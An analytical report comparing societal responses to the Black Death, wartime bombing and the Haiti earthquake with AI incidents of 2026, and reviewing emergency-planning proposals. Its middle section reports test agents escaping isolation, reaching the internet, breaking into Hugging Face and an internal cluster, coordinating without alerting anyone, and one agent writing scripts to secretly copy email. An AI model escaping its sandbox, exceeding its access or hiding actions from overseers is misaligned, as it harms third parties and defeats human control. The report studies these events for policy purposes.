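Edward postponed the Parliament due to meet in January 1349, and according to The National Archives' *Plague*, it could not meet at all that year. Instead, a smaller body, a Great Council in London, issued the Ordinance of Labourers during the epidemic (Amor 2025). With so many workers dead, the survivors could ask for much higher pay. The ordinance required them to accept the wages customary before the plague, and required healthy people under 60 who had no land or trade to work for anyone who demanded their labour.

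Parliament met again in February 1351 and reinforced the ordinance with the Statute of Labourers, which set maximum wages for particular jobs. New Justices of Labourers enforced it, sitting four times a year in each county. Bailey (2025) notes that historians agree these justices were an innovation but disagree about how new the rest of the law was. A government that had just lost so many of its subjects was still able to set up new enforcement in every county.

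Local courts kept working too. In June 1349, the manor court at Walsham in Suffolk recorded the deaths of 103 tenants and dealt with the inheritance of their land. But courts did not always stay open during plague. Payling (2020), in *Plague, prorogation and the suspension of the courts in fifteenth-century England*, describes how the king suspended a royal court for a whole term in 1464, during a far less deadly outbreak. Payling calls this a sensible precaution, so a court's closure does not by itself show that the government had broken down.

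The government did almost nothing effective about the plague itself, because nobody knew what caused it. Edward ordered the mayor of London to have the streets cleaned because he believed that filth was infecting the air. His labour law dealt with a consequence of the plague, higher wages, which were a problem mainly for employers. Fordham University's *Ordinance of Laborers, 1349* opens by stating that the king had consulted prelates and nobles, who were large landowners. Labourers had no say, either then or in the Parliament of 1351. The law also restricted food prices, which helped people who bought their food, but its main purpose was to hold down pay.

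Palmer (2000) argues in *English Law in the Age of the Black Death, 1348-1381* that the king's government used harsh new legal remedies to preserve traditional society. Parliament let local communities put fines collected under the wage law towards their taxes, which gave taxpayers a reason to support the law. When wages rose anyway, Parliament made the penalties harsher, and in 1361 it allowed officials to brand labourers who ran away. Rebels in the great revolt of 1381 attacked some of the justices who had enforced the law. So England's rulers could still discuss a problem and legislate together, but the people harmed by their decision could correct it only by evasion or revolt.

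### Germany and Japan under bombing

In November 1944 the US government set up the Strategic Bombing Survey to find out what its bombing had achieved. The plan provided for 300 civilian and 850 military staff. Its staff examined factories and official records and interviewed thousands of civilians after the war.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) estimates that air attacks killed at least 305,000 German civilians and left 7.5 million homeless. People lost faith in victory and in their leaders, but they kept working efficiently as long as they had the means, which the Survey attributed partly to the police state's power over them. Weapons output rose until mid-1944. Hamburg, where a firestorm in July 1943 killed tens of thousands, regained about 80% of its industrial productivity within five months.

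Attacks on the railways damaged the German economy more than attacks on homes had. From the autumn of 1944, mines could not send enough coal to power stations and factories, and the Survey judged the attack on transport to be the decisive blow to the economy. Workers were still willing to turn up, but many had nothing to work with. This resembles a disempowerment spiral, because repair crews also needed the coal and trains that the bombing had stopped.

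The Survey's later report on Japan estimated that bombing had killed about 330,000 civilians. According to Clarke's summary, the report found that people mostly behaved in an orderly way, apart from some uncontrolled flight during the Tokyo firestorm. The share of Japanese who doubted that their country could win rose from 10% in December 1944 to 68% just before the surrender, but most of them still obeyed orders.

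The morale figures come from people talking to the army that had defeated them. Some may have exaggerated how early they lost faith, to distance themselves from the old government. The finding that they kept working is more reliable, because the Survey could compare it with production records.

The Japanese government could still investigate and make decisions under severe attack, but only barely. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Tokyo lost most of its contact with the city. The physicist Yoshio Nishina arrived on 8 August and confirmed that the weapon was atomic. On the night of 9 August, the six men who directed the war were evenly divided over the terms of surrender, and Emperor Hirohito broke the tie. Army officers attempted a coup to stop him. The public learned of the decision when he announced it on the radio on 15 August.

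Germany lacked public debate before the war began, so bombing did not cause it. Hitler's cabinet had last met in 1938. Britain's Parliament kept working under bombing that was less destructive than Germany's. After a raid destroyed the chamber of the House of Commons in May 1941, its members moved to other rooms. In July 1942 they debated a motion of no confidence in Churchill's direction of the war and rejected it by 475 votes to 25.

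As a share of national population, all these losses were small compared with those of the Black Death. By the Survey's figures, bombing killed about 0.4% of Germany's population and 0.5% of Japan's. A bombed city could usually get food, doctors and engineers from the rest of the country. Hiroshima lost its mayor and most of its medical staff, but trains were running through the city again two days after the explosion.

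### Haiti after the earthquake

The earthquake of 12 January 2010 struck Haiti's capital, where most of the government worked. GAO's *Haiti Reconstruction* (2011) gives an estimate of 230,000 deaths, about 2% of the population, including more than 16,000 government personnel. A US government fact sheet, *Fast Fact on U.S. Government's Work in Haiti*, reports that the earthquake destroyed 28 of 29 ministry buildings, the parliament and the national police headquarters, and that the civil service lost up to 30% of its staff. If GAO's count of 16,000 were 30% of the civil service, Haiti would have had only about 53,000 civil servants, so the percentage may be too high.

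The earthquake destroyed buildings and killed staff. *Haiti Earthquake 2010*, a case study by GFDRR, a disaster fund at the World Bank, points out that the state also lost institutional memory, its dead officials' knowledge of how things had worked. Many foreign helpers died too. The UN mission in Haiti lost its head and about 100 other staff.

President René Préval survived and ran the government from a police building near the airport. Within days he let the US military take control of air traffic there. Haitian officials still made decisions, which according to the Haitian human-rights network RNDDH (2020) included burying the dead in mass graves, moving survivors and taking over private land to house them. But foreign governments and organisations had most of the money. The office of the UN's special envoy later calculated that only about 1% of emergency relief funding had gone to the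 Haitian government.

More than 200 Haitian and foreign experts assessed the damage in February and March. According to the Government of the Republic of Haiti's *Haiti Earthquake PDNA* (2010), the government directed this work, with technical support from the UN, the World Bank and others. GFDRR reports that the experts put damage and losses at $7.8 billion, or 120% of a year's national income.

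In April, Haiti's parliament extended the state of emergency and approved an Interim Haiti Recovery Commission for 18 months. The prime minister and the former US president Bill Clinton co-chaired it. GAO lists the commission's tasks as coordinating donors, planning, approving reconstruction projects and providing accountability. Half its voting members were Haitian and half represented foreign donors, who got a vote if they pledged enough money. Haiti had postponed its elections because of the earthquake, and the lower house's term ran out in May, so for much of the emergency there was no working parliament to supervise the commission.

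The joint Interim Haiti Recovery Commission could in principle have been a good place to deliberate. Its own report, *Haiti One Year Later*, counted labour unions, businesses and civil society groups among those on its board and staff. But in December 2010 its Haitian members complained in a letter that they received little information and their role was mostly to endorse what others had decided. GAO found that the Commission was still not fully operational about five months before its mandate ended, partly because it had been slow to hire staff. CEPR, a Washington think tank critical of the relief effort, highlighted another GAO finding, that the projects the Commission approved did not match the government's funding priorities.

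The Commission's mandate was supposed to end with a handover to a Haitian agency. It expired on 21 October 2011 without an official statement, and the Commission never resumed its work. CEPR reported that some members of parliament were already reluctant to vote for an extension.

Outside help also brought cholera to Haiti. In October 2010, sewage from a UN peacekeepers' camp started an outbreak that killed nearly 10,000 people over the following years. Scientists soon traced it to the camp, but the UN did not acknowledge its role until 2016, and Haitians had no way to make it correct the mistake sooner.

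### Order without deliberation

The table applies the six steps of a deliberate collective response to these cases. The entries for bombing cover the last years of the war.

| Step | England, 1348–1351 | Germany and Japan | Haiti, 2010–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the cause | No, for the plague | Yes, within days for the atomic bomb | Yes |
| Weighing options | King, churchmen and nobles, later Parliament | A few leaders | Haitian officials and foreign donors |
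| Authorising | Council, then Parliament | Hitler in Germany; the emperor, in the end, in Japan | Parliament at first, then largely the Commission |
| Carrying out | Many prosecutions, limited effect on wages | Yes, until transport and supplies failed | Mostly foreign agencies |
| Correcting | Harsher penalties | Very little before defeat | Weak |

All of these societies kept some order, and none lost all six steps. This counts against the simplest version of the disabling view, in which mass death leaves nobody able to act. Haiti came closest to that, and it got the capacity it lacked from abroad.

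Societies under mass loss kept order better than they kept the ability to deliberate. People can bury the dead, mend a railway or pay a fine out of habit or fear, without being consulted. To weigh options as a group, they also need reliable information, a place to meet and enough power to refuse a bad proposal. A study that counted open courts and busy factories would therefore overestimate how much of the capacity for a collective response had survived.

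Most of this weakness existed before the mass loss. Labourers had no voice in Parliament before the plague, and Germans had no say under Hitler before the bombing. Foreign donors were powerful in Haiti before 2010, though the earthquake clearly gave them more control. A disaster seems to make existing inequalities in power matter more, because the people who still have money, soldiers or communications can act while others wait. This pattern fits displacement, in which a few people decide without the rest, better than disablement. Formal limits on emergency powers would have protected Haitians only partly, because much of the power had passed to foreigners whom Haitian law did not bind.

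### What the cases cannot test

Survivors and surviving institutions produced nearly all of this evidence. The English records come largely from landlords and royal clerks, and a village that collapsed would have left few or no documents. Disaster researchers interview people who escaped the fire, and they might describe the crowd more favorably than those who died would have.

Medieval England was also harder to disable than a modern country in some respects. Most families grew much of their own food, and the royal government had few staff to lose. A village that lost half its people had more land for each survivor, but a modern city would not have more electricity per resident after losing half its electrical engineers. But modern governments understand epidemics far better than Edward III did and can call for help within minutes.

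A catastrophe that struck every continent might leave no undamaged country to send help, and a global version of Haiti's experience could come much closer to disablement. England had little outside help during the plague, but it also had no power grids or modern hospitals to keep running.

Bombing was the only one of these hazards that involved an adversary, as an AI catastrophe might. The Allies chose their targets and could learn from earlier raids. When they concentrated on the networks that everything else relied on, German resilience helped much less. An AI system that could find those networks sooner might do more damage with less effort, though nobody knows whether an AI system could do this.

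The English and the Haitians also only had to survive the original hazard, not stop it. The first wave of plague died down even though no one understood the disease, and the earthquake's main shock lasted less than a minute. Germany and Japan ended the bombing by surrendering to governments that were willing to stop it.

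## What the AI incidents of 2026 did to coordination

The AI incidents of 2026 caused far smaller losses than the Black Death or the bombing of Japan, but they show how companies and governments behave when the trouble comes from AI systems rather than a virus or an army. The most serious was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The halt of flights across the United States in November is also useful, although investigators have found no sign that AI caused it, because many people suspected an attack and officials had to explain the failure before they understood it.

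### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they bypassed both restrictions. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in began |
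|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet | About six weeks before |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that agents had caused | 6 days before |
| 11 July | Agents start running commands on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | 2 to 5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public that an AI agent system broke in, but does not know which model | 5 |
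| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports | 46 |

Hugging Face gave no exact day for the detection. It wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had noticed the intrusion "earlier this week".

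OpenAI had two chances to catch the problem before the break-in. The team that saw the agents' messages in late May did not convey how important they were to the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July. Those leaders had the damaged system rebuilt, which happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Gruetzemacher's warning about resetting a system without understanding its failure fits this episode well, although nobody at OpenAI yet thought they were facing a loss of control.

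Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran a publicly downloadable model on their own machines and did in hours what they said would usually take days. Most hospitals and town councils could not switch so easily, because they have neither the machines nor the specialists.

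### How long the response took

Hugging Face met the time condition on its own network by acting before the harm became irreversible. It removed the intruder and replaced stolen credentials without first having to find out whose agents had broken in.

That left the source, OpenAI's tests, still running. From 13 to 19 July the agents moved through OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, a day before it linked them to Hugging Face. If the harm had become irreversible after a week, only Hugging Face would have responded in time.

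OpenAI took eight days to notice the activity and one more to link it to the break-in, so instant attribution would have saved only one day. Faster decisions would have saved even less time. For an incident like this one, spending on monitoring would probably save more time than spending on emergency committees.

About 1,200 agents took part in the message exchange. According to the outside investigators, none of them alerted a person, and only a handful considered doing so.

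The dates give a fair idea of how long people took to respond, but not of how long they had, or would have in a worse case, because the agents were looking for answers to a test and showed no sign of trying to do wider damage. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

### What the public could find out

In a short first public account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary and promised a technical report. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Two days later the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls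 for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* quotes him as saying that an unprecedented event "deserves an unprecedented response".

There were decent reasons to wait before publishing a fuller account. One published on 21 July might well have been wrong, since OpenAI added on 28 July that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. But for five weeks, other companies running their own agents had little to check their defences against.

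*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, September 2026) examines this delay as a failure of crisis communication. Tomer Simon works at Microsoft Security and has a background in crisis informatics, the study of how people find and share information in disasters. He compares the July intrusion with an earlier incident, in which OpenAI agents doing research tasks made about 17,000 edits to a disused German programming wiki from May onwards. An outside group, the Nightingale Collective, reconstructed that activity, and OpenAI issued a statement about it on 5 September.

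Most of the paper is about the agents. Simon argues that they behaved rather like people whose telephones fail in an earthquake, gathering on whatever channel still worked and making up rules for using it. They were well organised but sometimes badly informed. Many wrongly believed that an automated scorer would inspect the record of their work, and they confirmed this to one another. Some signed their messages cryptographically, which could show who had made a claim but not whether it was true.

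Simon thinks the organisations responsible also failed to coordinate. Both incidents became public late, and by different routes. OpenAI acknowledged that no agreed standard covered the disclosure of such behaviour, then published its own framework, which does not bind anyone else. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the main outside investigation on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the final text and influenced its emphasis. It let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and the full records are still not public.

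He proposes that laboratories, cloud companies and regulators write a procedure together before the next incident. It would define what they must report, require them to preserve the evidence, and set the terms for independent investigators to see it. As a precedent, he cites his own work with Israeli and Jordanian rescuers, who developed a joint procedure for an earthquake affecting both countries. In one exercise, a team using social media found 95.45% of the simulated casualties, compared with 86.36% for a team using conventional methods.

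The exercise only weakly supports the proposal. Those percentages would fit 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may have been two people. Rescuers from two countries also share a goal after an earthquake, whereas AI companies compete and may face lawsuits over what they disclose. Simon worked from published accounts, and both incidents involved the same company's agents. His description of the disclosure problem is more convincing than his evidence for the solution, and the description does not depend on the comparison with human crowds.

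### What companies and governments did next

Several measures that people might credit to the intrusion came before it, so it cannot have caused them. On 24 June the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance asking financial firms to make sure they can override or switch off their AI models. Illinois's SB 315, a law on advanced AI, was ready for signature before the intrusion, and the governor signed it on 6 July. The July events may have made these measures easier to defend.

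| Step | Date in 2026 | Link to the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance | 24 June | None; it came first |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed 6 July | None; it came first |
| OpenAI's isolation of the main model and delay of training | From July | Direct, by OpenAI's own account |
| Call by Finland and Norway for binding controls | September | Plausible |
| Proposal by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, to slow the pace of development | September | Plausible |
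| US–China dialogue on AI | September | Possible |
| White House accord with AI companies | September | Plausible, but voluntary |

OpenAI's own measures are the most clearly linked to the July intrusion. The company says that in response it isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs for its most advanced models and tightened security. But it says some of its new safeguards were also a response to the abilities of Astra, a model it was about to release. Anthropic paused some of its training too, after finding that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Because the companies had several reasons to be careful at once, nobody can tell how much of their caution came from the July intrusion.

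The governments' steps are even harder to trace. According to the Hindustan Times, the Finnish president and Norwegian prime minister called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail them. Those measures would address the kind of failure seen in July quite directly, but their joint declaration does not bind the countries where the largest developers are. The White House accord involved those developers, but they can leave it. In late November, US federal law still had the reporting gap that Fischer and Presta describe.

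The July intrusion has not led governments to take lasting joint action that required sacrifice. OpenAI's delay was a sacrifice, but it was temporary and only one company's decision. On 19 November Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new leading models and that Anthropic was about to go public. By then OpenAI had also let outside evaluators work partly inside the company, a change that may last longer than its delay. Amodei had promoted this idea in September, though Zvi calls OpenAI's evaluators only "somewhat embedded".

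The incidents continued. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The increase is small, and people probably looked harder after the news from Hugging Face. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It did so within a few weeks, even though nobody outside the company had been harmed, which is a modest sign that disclosure was becoming more routine.

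### The halt of flights in November

On Thursday 12 November a failure at Microsoft cut off email and other office services around the world for more than a day. The next afternoon, controllers at US air traffic centres began receiving inconsistent data. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy put the start of the fault at about 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time. At about 3:54 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered all departures to stop, and it lifted the order at 8:15, according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026). The agency counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day.

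Officials therefore acted within 18 minutes, long before they knew the cause. They could act that quickly because one agency had authority over every departure and because keeping aircraft on the ground is nearly always safe. There may be no equally safe option in an AI incident, since switching off a model that hospitals or banks depend on could also do harm.

Their explanations changed over the next three weeks.

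| Date | Who spoke | What they said about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Markwayne Mullin, Homeland Security secretary | No cyberattack; apparently mechanical; officials still looking |
| 14 November | Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA | No evidence of hostile action or of AI; root cause unknown |
| 16 November | Duffy | Either faulty equipment or a faulty installation |
| 30 November | L3Harris, the contractor | Two types of router were incompatible |
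| 1 December | Bedford | A bad installation on a faulty fibre-optic line |
| 2 December | Duffy | The contractor's error, poor monitoring and too little FAA oversight |

Some of Mullin's first statements were more careful than others. The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "no cyberattack", while adding that officials were still looking. Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026), in *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*, quote a more cautious version, that officials had no reason "as of right now" to believe it was a threat. The second statement was better that evening. People were already speculating that a new AI tool the FAA was introducing was involved, and its maker denied any connection.

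Bedford told reporters the next day that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" (IBTimes UK, *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, 2026). After a preliminary inquiry, Microsoft also ruled out AI agents and cyber activity. It blamed a software defect introduced in July, which surfaced when traffic rose while about 14% of server capacity was already unavailable.

Technicians found the faulty equipment within hours, but it took much longer to establish why it had failed. WFTV's *Congress skeptical as Trump officials seek $50B for air travel system* reports that they traced the trouble on the day of the halt to a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The flood of data from it had disrupted 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. Bedford could not tell Congress what had probably happened until 1 December. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation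 led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports his account that a technician tried and failed to install the router on 21 October, then forced the installation through on 13 November without realising that the fibre-optic line had a fault.

L3Harris blamed incompatible equipment, which would make the router's design part of the problem, but Duffy told senators that the equipment was sound and the contractor had set it up wrongly. He also said L3Harris had not yet handed over its logs from the outage, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that the company disputes this. Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate. Officials were arguing over access to the records almost three weeks after the outage, even though the equipment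 was ordinary and the government pays the contractor about $1 billion a year. An AI developer that is not a government contractor would have less reason to hand over its logs quickly.

### Suspicion and quick denials

Many travellers did not believe the official explanation, or did not know what to believe. One passenger stranded in San Diego told CityNews that she could not tell what was true because so many people were saying different things (*Could everything be broken?*, 2026). More failures followed at banks and other companies. One, at the software company Workday, began during a test of its backup site, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

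Some people in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. This was not panic in Quarantelli's sense, since the buyers did not abandon their children, but it shows that the denials did not reassure everyone. Experts in the same report suggest that AI now finds software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, which makes accidents during maintenance more likely. That may be true in general, but the published findings do not support it as an explanation for the flight halt or the Microsoft failure.

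In November, several officials spoke within a day and said what they had not yet established, and Congress then questioned them in public. Officials had been less open in some earlier emergencies. After three Israeli teenagers were kidnapped, the army banned the publication of information, and Simon found that officials corrected none of the rumours he studied on WhatsApp.

Their denials have held up so far, but this is a weak test of their ability to recognise an attack, because most large outages are accidents. The previous nationwide halt, in January 2023, also raised fears of a cyberattack, and the FAA later found that contract workers had deleted files by mistake. A spokesman who always denied an attack, without looking at any evidence, would have been right both times. A harder test would be an outage caused by an AI agent that hid evidence of its actions. In July, an incident of roughly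 that kind went unnoticed at OpenAI for eight days.

### How the four views fare

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe disables those who must respond | OpenAI's detection was slow, and filters blocked Hugging Face's analysis | Every organisation involved kept working |
| A crisis makes joint action possible | New commitments by companies and governments by the end of September | Most were voluntary or temporary |
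| Warnings are ignored or misread | Early signs at OpenAI went unrecognised, and new models soon followed | OpenAI itself called the intrusion a "warning shot" and delayed training |
| Emergencies belong to the executive | The FAA stopped departures within 18 minutes | Speed did not help anyone find the cause |

The incidents of 2026 gave slightly less support to the view that a crisis makes joint action possible than its supporters might have hoped. Governments adopted two conventions five months after Chernobyl, but nearly five months after the Hugging Face intrusion they had only statements of intent, talks and a voluntary accord. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the intrusion hurt nobody. The November outages, however, fit Kingdon's account of policy windows. Duffy used the flight halt to press Congress for $50.1 billion for the air travel system, including projects that had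 little to do with routers. Senators of both parties resisted, although several were willing to pay to replace old cables.

People who expect warnings to fail can point to the new models and to the reaction in late July. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a technology columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the intrusion implied. But not everyone dismissed the event. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to play it down and instead described it as evidence of a danger to the world. A fairer reading is that people took the warning seriously and then did less than it seemed to call for.

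The flight halt supports the executive view, but the FAA was using an ordinary power it already had, over a system it runs. It lifted the halt the same evening, partly because grounding aircraft is expensive and unpopular. In July, the people in a position to act quickly were security staff at two companies. Whether an AI emergency should fall to the executive therefore depends on whether a government would know about it in time, and in July OpenAI itself did not know for more than a week.

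The 2026 incidents are not evidence for or against the claim that a near-existential incident would disable the collective response. Every institution survived in July, but ministries and networks should survive a break-in that kills nobody whether or not the claim is true.

Small incidents can still help measure how long people take to respond, though conditions in July were favourable. The agents did not try to cripple the people investigating them, telephones and power worked, and the victim was a technology company with skilled security staff. On the other hand, nobody had practised for such an event, and Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

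The intrusion also sets a lower bound on both thresholds. It was not severe enough to move governments to binding joint action, so the action threshold for that kind of response lies above it. It did no lasting damage to anyone's ability to contain the threat, so the critical threshold lies above it too. The intrusion does not show how far above it either threshold lies, or which of the two is lower.

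## Whether decisions made in advance hold in an emergency

Nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face had practised for an event like the July intrusion, so their staff decided most things as they went along. People on several sides of the argument about AI disasters want to make the important decisions early or have treaty drafts ready. They assume that a decision made in calm conditions will still suit the emergency, and that people will stick to it.

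### Rules for people under pressure

The law professor Stephen Holmes supports such rules with an example from a hospital (*In Case of Emergency*, 2009). Two nurses were preparing to give his unconscious daughter a blood transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from the daughter's chart, then they swapped and did it again. They knew delay was dangerous but took the time anyway, because people under pressure make avoidable mistakes and giving the wrong blood can kill.

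Holmes thinks rules like this also keep people calm and save time, since nobody has to work out who does what. They also help with two common failings: missing a second danger while focused on the first, and refusing to admit a mistake. He cites a five-step checklist for intensive care units in Michigan, which included washing hands and wearing sterile gowns. Bloodstream infections fell by two thirds within three months of its introduction.

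Holmes was arguing against the claim, common in the Bush administration, that a president fighting terrorists must be free of legal rules. Defenders of that claim could object that trauma doctors see the same injuries again and again, while the September 11 attacks were new. Holmes accepts the difference but replies that responders freeze, fixate or panic in familiar ways whatever the threat is, so people can write rules against those failings without knowing what the threat will be.

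A rule that two teams must separately check the cause of an AI incident before anyone cuts off a city's power would be useful with almost any kind of AI. But the teams would still need to know something about the system to decide which machines to switch off.

Holmes also admits that some rules make things worse. A US office that protects research subjects banned the Michigan checklist because patients and staff had not given informed consent. Similarly, in July, safety filters meant to stop hackers blocked the people investigating a hack.

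### Plans that only reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke, whose work on panic supports trusting the public, trusts official plans much less. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he studied plans for nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and large oil spills, and called many of them "fantasy documents" because they have no chance of working but make an organisation look in control. A company that wants to run something dangerous has to persuade regulators and neighbours that it could handle an accident, and a thick plan may persuade them whether or not it would work.

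One of his cases is oil-spill planning for Prince William Sound in Alaska, where the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. The pipeline company had said its crews could reach a spill in about five hours, but they took more than twice as long, partly because their barge was out of service. When a BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, Clarke's publisher, the University of Chicago Press, asked him to comment. Its *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* presents the spill as confirming his predictions. BP's plan for the Gulf listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live there.

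Clarke and Perrow examined the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, which never opened commercially, largely because local officials refused to accept that people could evacuate the area in time. They point out that evacuation plans like Shoreham's rest on little or no experience. This is probably the most important difference from Holmes's hospital, because nobody has ever evacuated Long Island, whereas nurses give transfusions every day and soon find out if a procedure fails. A plan for a severe AI incident is more like Shoreham's plan than the hospital's procedures.

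Clarke's cases have weaknesses too. Plans that work well rarely become scandals, so someone who looks for bad plans after disasters will find plenty. Shoreham never had an accident, so it is hard to know how badly the evacuation would have gone.

### What pandemic preparedness predicted

Covid-19 allows a broader test. In October 2019, just before the pandemic began, the first Global Health Security Index rated 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, against an average of 40.2. It later reported more than 1.1 million Covid-19 deaths, one of the worst records among rich countries.

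Early studies found little relation between a country's preparedness score and how it fared, and in some of them better-prepared countries did worse. These findings support Clarke less strongly than they seem to, because the studies mostly compared reported deaths, which depend on how many old people a country has and how well it counts deaths.

Suppose, for example, that a disease kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. In a country where 20% of people are over 65, 100,000 infections spread evenly across ages would cause 1,080 deaths. In a country where 5% are over 65, they would cause 345. If the younger country records only half its deaths, it reports about 173. The older country then appears to have done about six times worse, although both had the same number of infections.

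Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems by comparing estimates of each country's excess deaths with the number expected given the ages of its people. After this adjustment, and after allowing for income, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. But this result appeared with one American institute's estimates of excess deaths and not with those of WHO or *The Economist*.

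Preparation may well have helped, but the evidence is not strong. A comparison of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found no meaningful relation between preparedness scores and infections. Countries whose people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, but that kind of trust is hard to create through planning. The scores measured whether a country had laboratories, laws and trained staff, but could not measure whether its leaders would use them.

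The American case fits this explanation. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Its draft report described confusion over who was in charge and problems getting medical supplies. Most of the weaknesses it found were still there a few months later.

### What the AI proposals settle beforehand

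Four recent sets of proposals for AI emergencies differ a good deal in what they decide and what they leave until later.

| Proposal | Settled beforehand | Who declares an emergency | Who orders a halt | Who reviews it | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made treaties and triggers | Draft texts, red lines and emergency powers | Nobody; powers start when preset conditions are met | National governments | Courts and elected bodies | Whether states adopt the drafts |
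| Scenario Response Registry | Each organisation's if-then plans | Each organisation, by its own trigger | Each organisation, for its own systems | A public authority | The content of each plan |
| Severity classes | Measures for each level of severity | Officials, under rules still to be written | Automatic systems, regulators or security officials | Depends on those rules | Everything, until governments adopt it |
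| US practices of October 2026 | Steps for companies that train and test agents | The company | The company, partly by automatic shutdown | Company leaders, with outside auditors | All ten practices |

Chatham House, which made the argument about crises and deadlock, also proposed the ready-made treaties. It wants states to agree now on a treaty's scope, main duties and wording, with parts they can add or leave out to suit the event. Its model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate. The United States had a full draft years before enough countries were ready to accept it. The example shows that a draft saves time once governments want an agreement, but it isn't evidence about emergencies, because there was no emergency in 2016.

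Chatham House also suggests leaving enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty for a later stage. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement took a similar approach, and the part they put off has kept the agreement from taking effect.

The paper proposes emergency powers within each country that start automatically under conditions set beforehand. A government could then quickly demand data from a company, temporarily restrict its operations and open channels to other governments. Wilkinson and colleagues want these triggers to be democratically accountable, and the paper calls for judicial limits and strict transparency. A renewal rule like Ackerman's would give the restrictions a definite end.

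*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) starts from the safety policies that AI companies already publish. Many of these policies contain triggers, such as a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards, but each company's triggers apply to its own models and deal with one type of hazard at a time. They do not cover, for instance, a model that copies itself out of the company's control but then fails to make itself more capable. In a crisis, companies and agencies would be discussing such a case for the first time, or without knowing what the others were thinking.

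Mengesha's remedy is the Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with changing members would write a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file dated plans for these scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, if a hospital network's plan relied on a cloud provider that intended to shut down in the same scenario, the authority could warn them.

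Mengesha thinks openness alone may improve coordination a good deal, without legal duties. He also suggests rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing power, and bonds that an organisation would lose if it failed to act on its own trigger. The bonds would make the plans much harder to ignore, but they would also give companies a reason to set triggers so high that they never had to act.

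Part of the argument rests on experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a climate disaster. When they do not know exactly how much is needed, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed. A registry would help participants predict what others will do, but it could not remove the uncertainty in those experiments, which was about where the dangerous threshold lies.

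Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers for accidents at three levels. At the lowest level, a company's own systems would stop an agent. At the next, regulators would order emergency shutdowns and separate parts of a national network, and at the highest, several countries would disconnect from one another. He thinks companies and governments could install many of these now with fairly little political difficulty. His measures against an adversarial AI system would need a national-security procedure for authorising each step.

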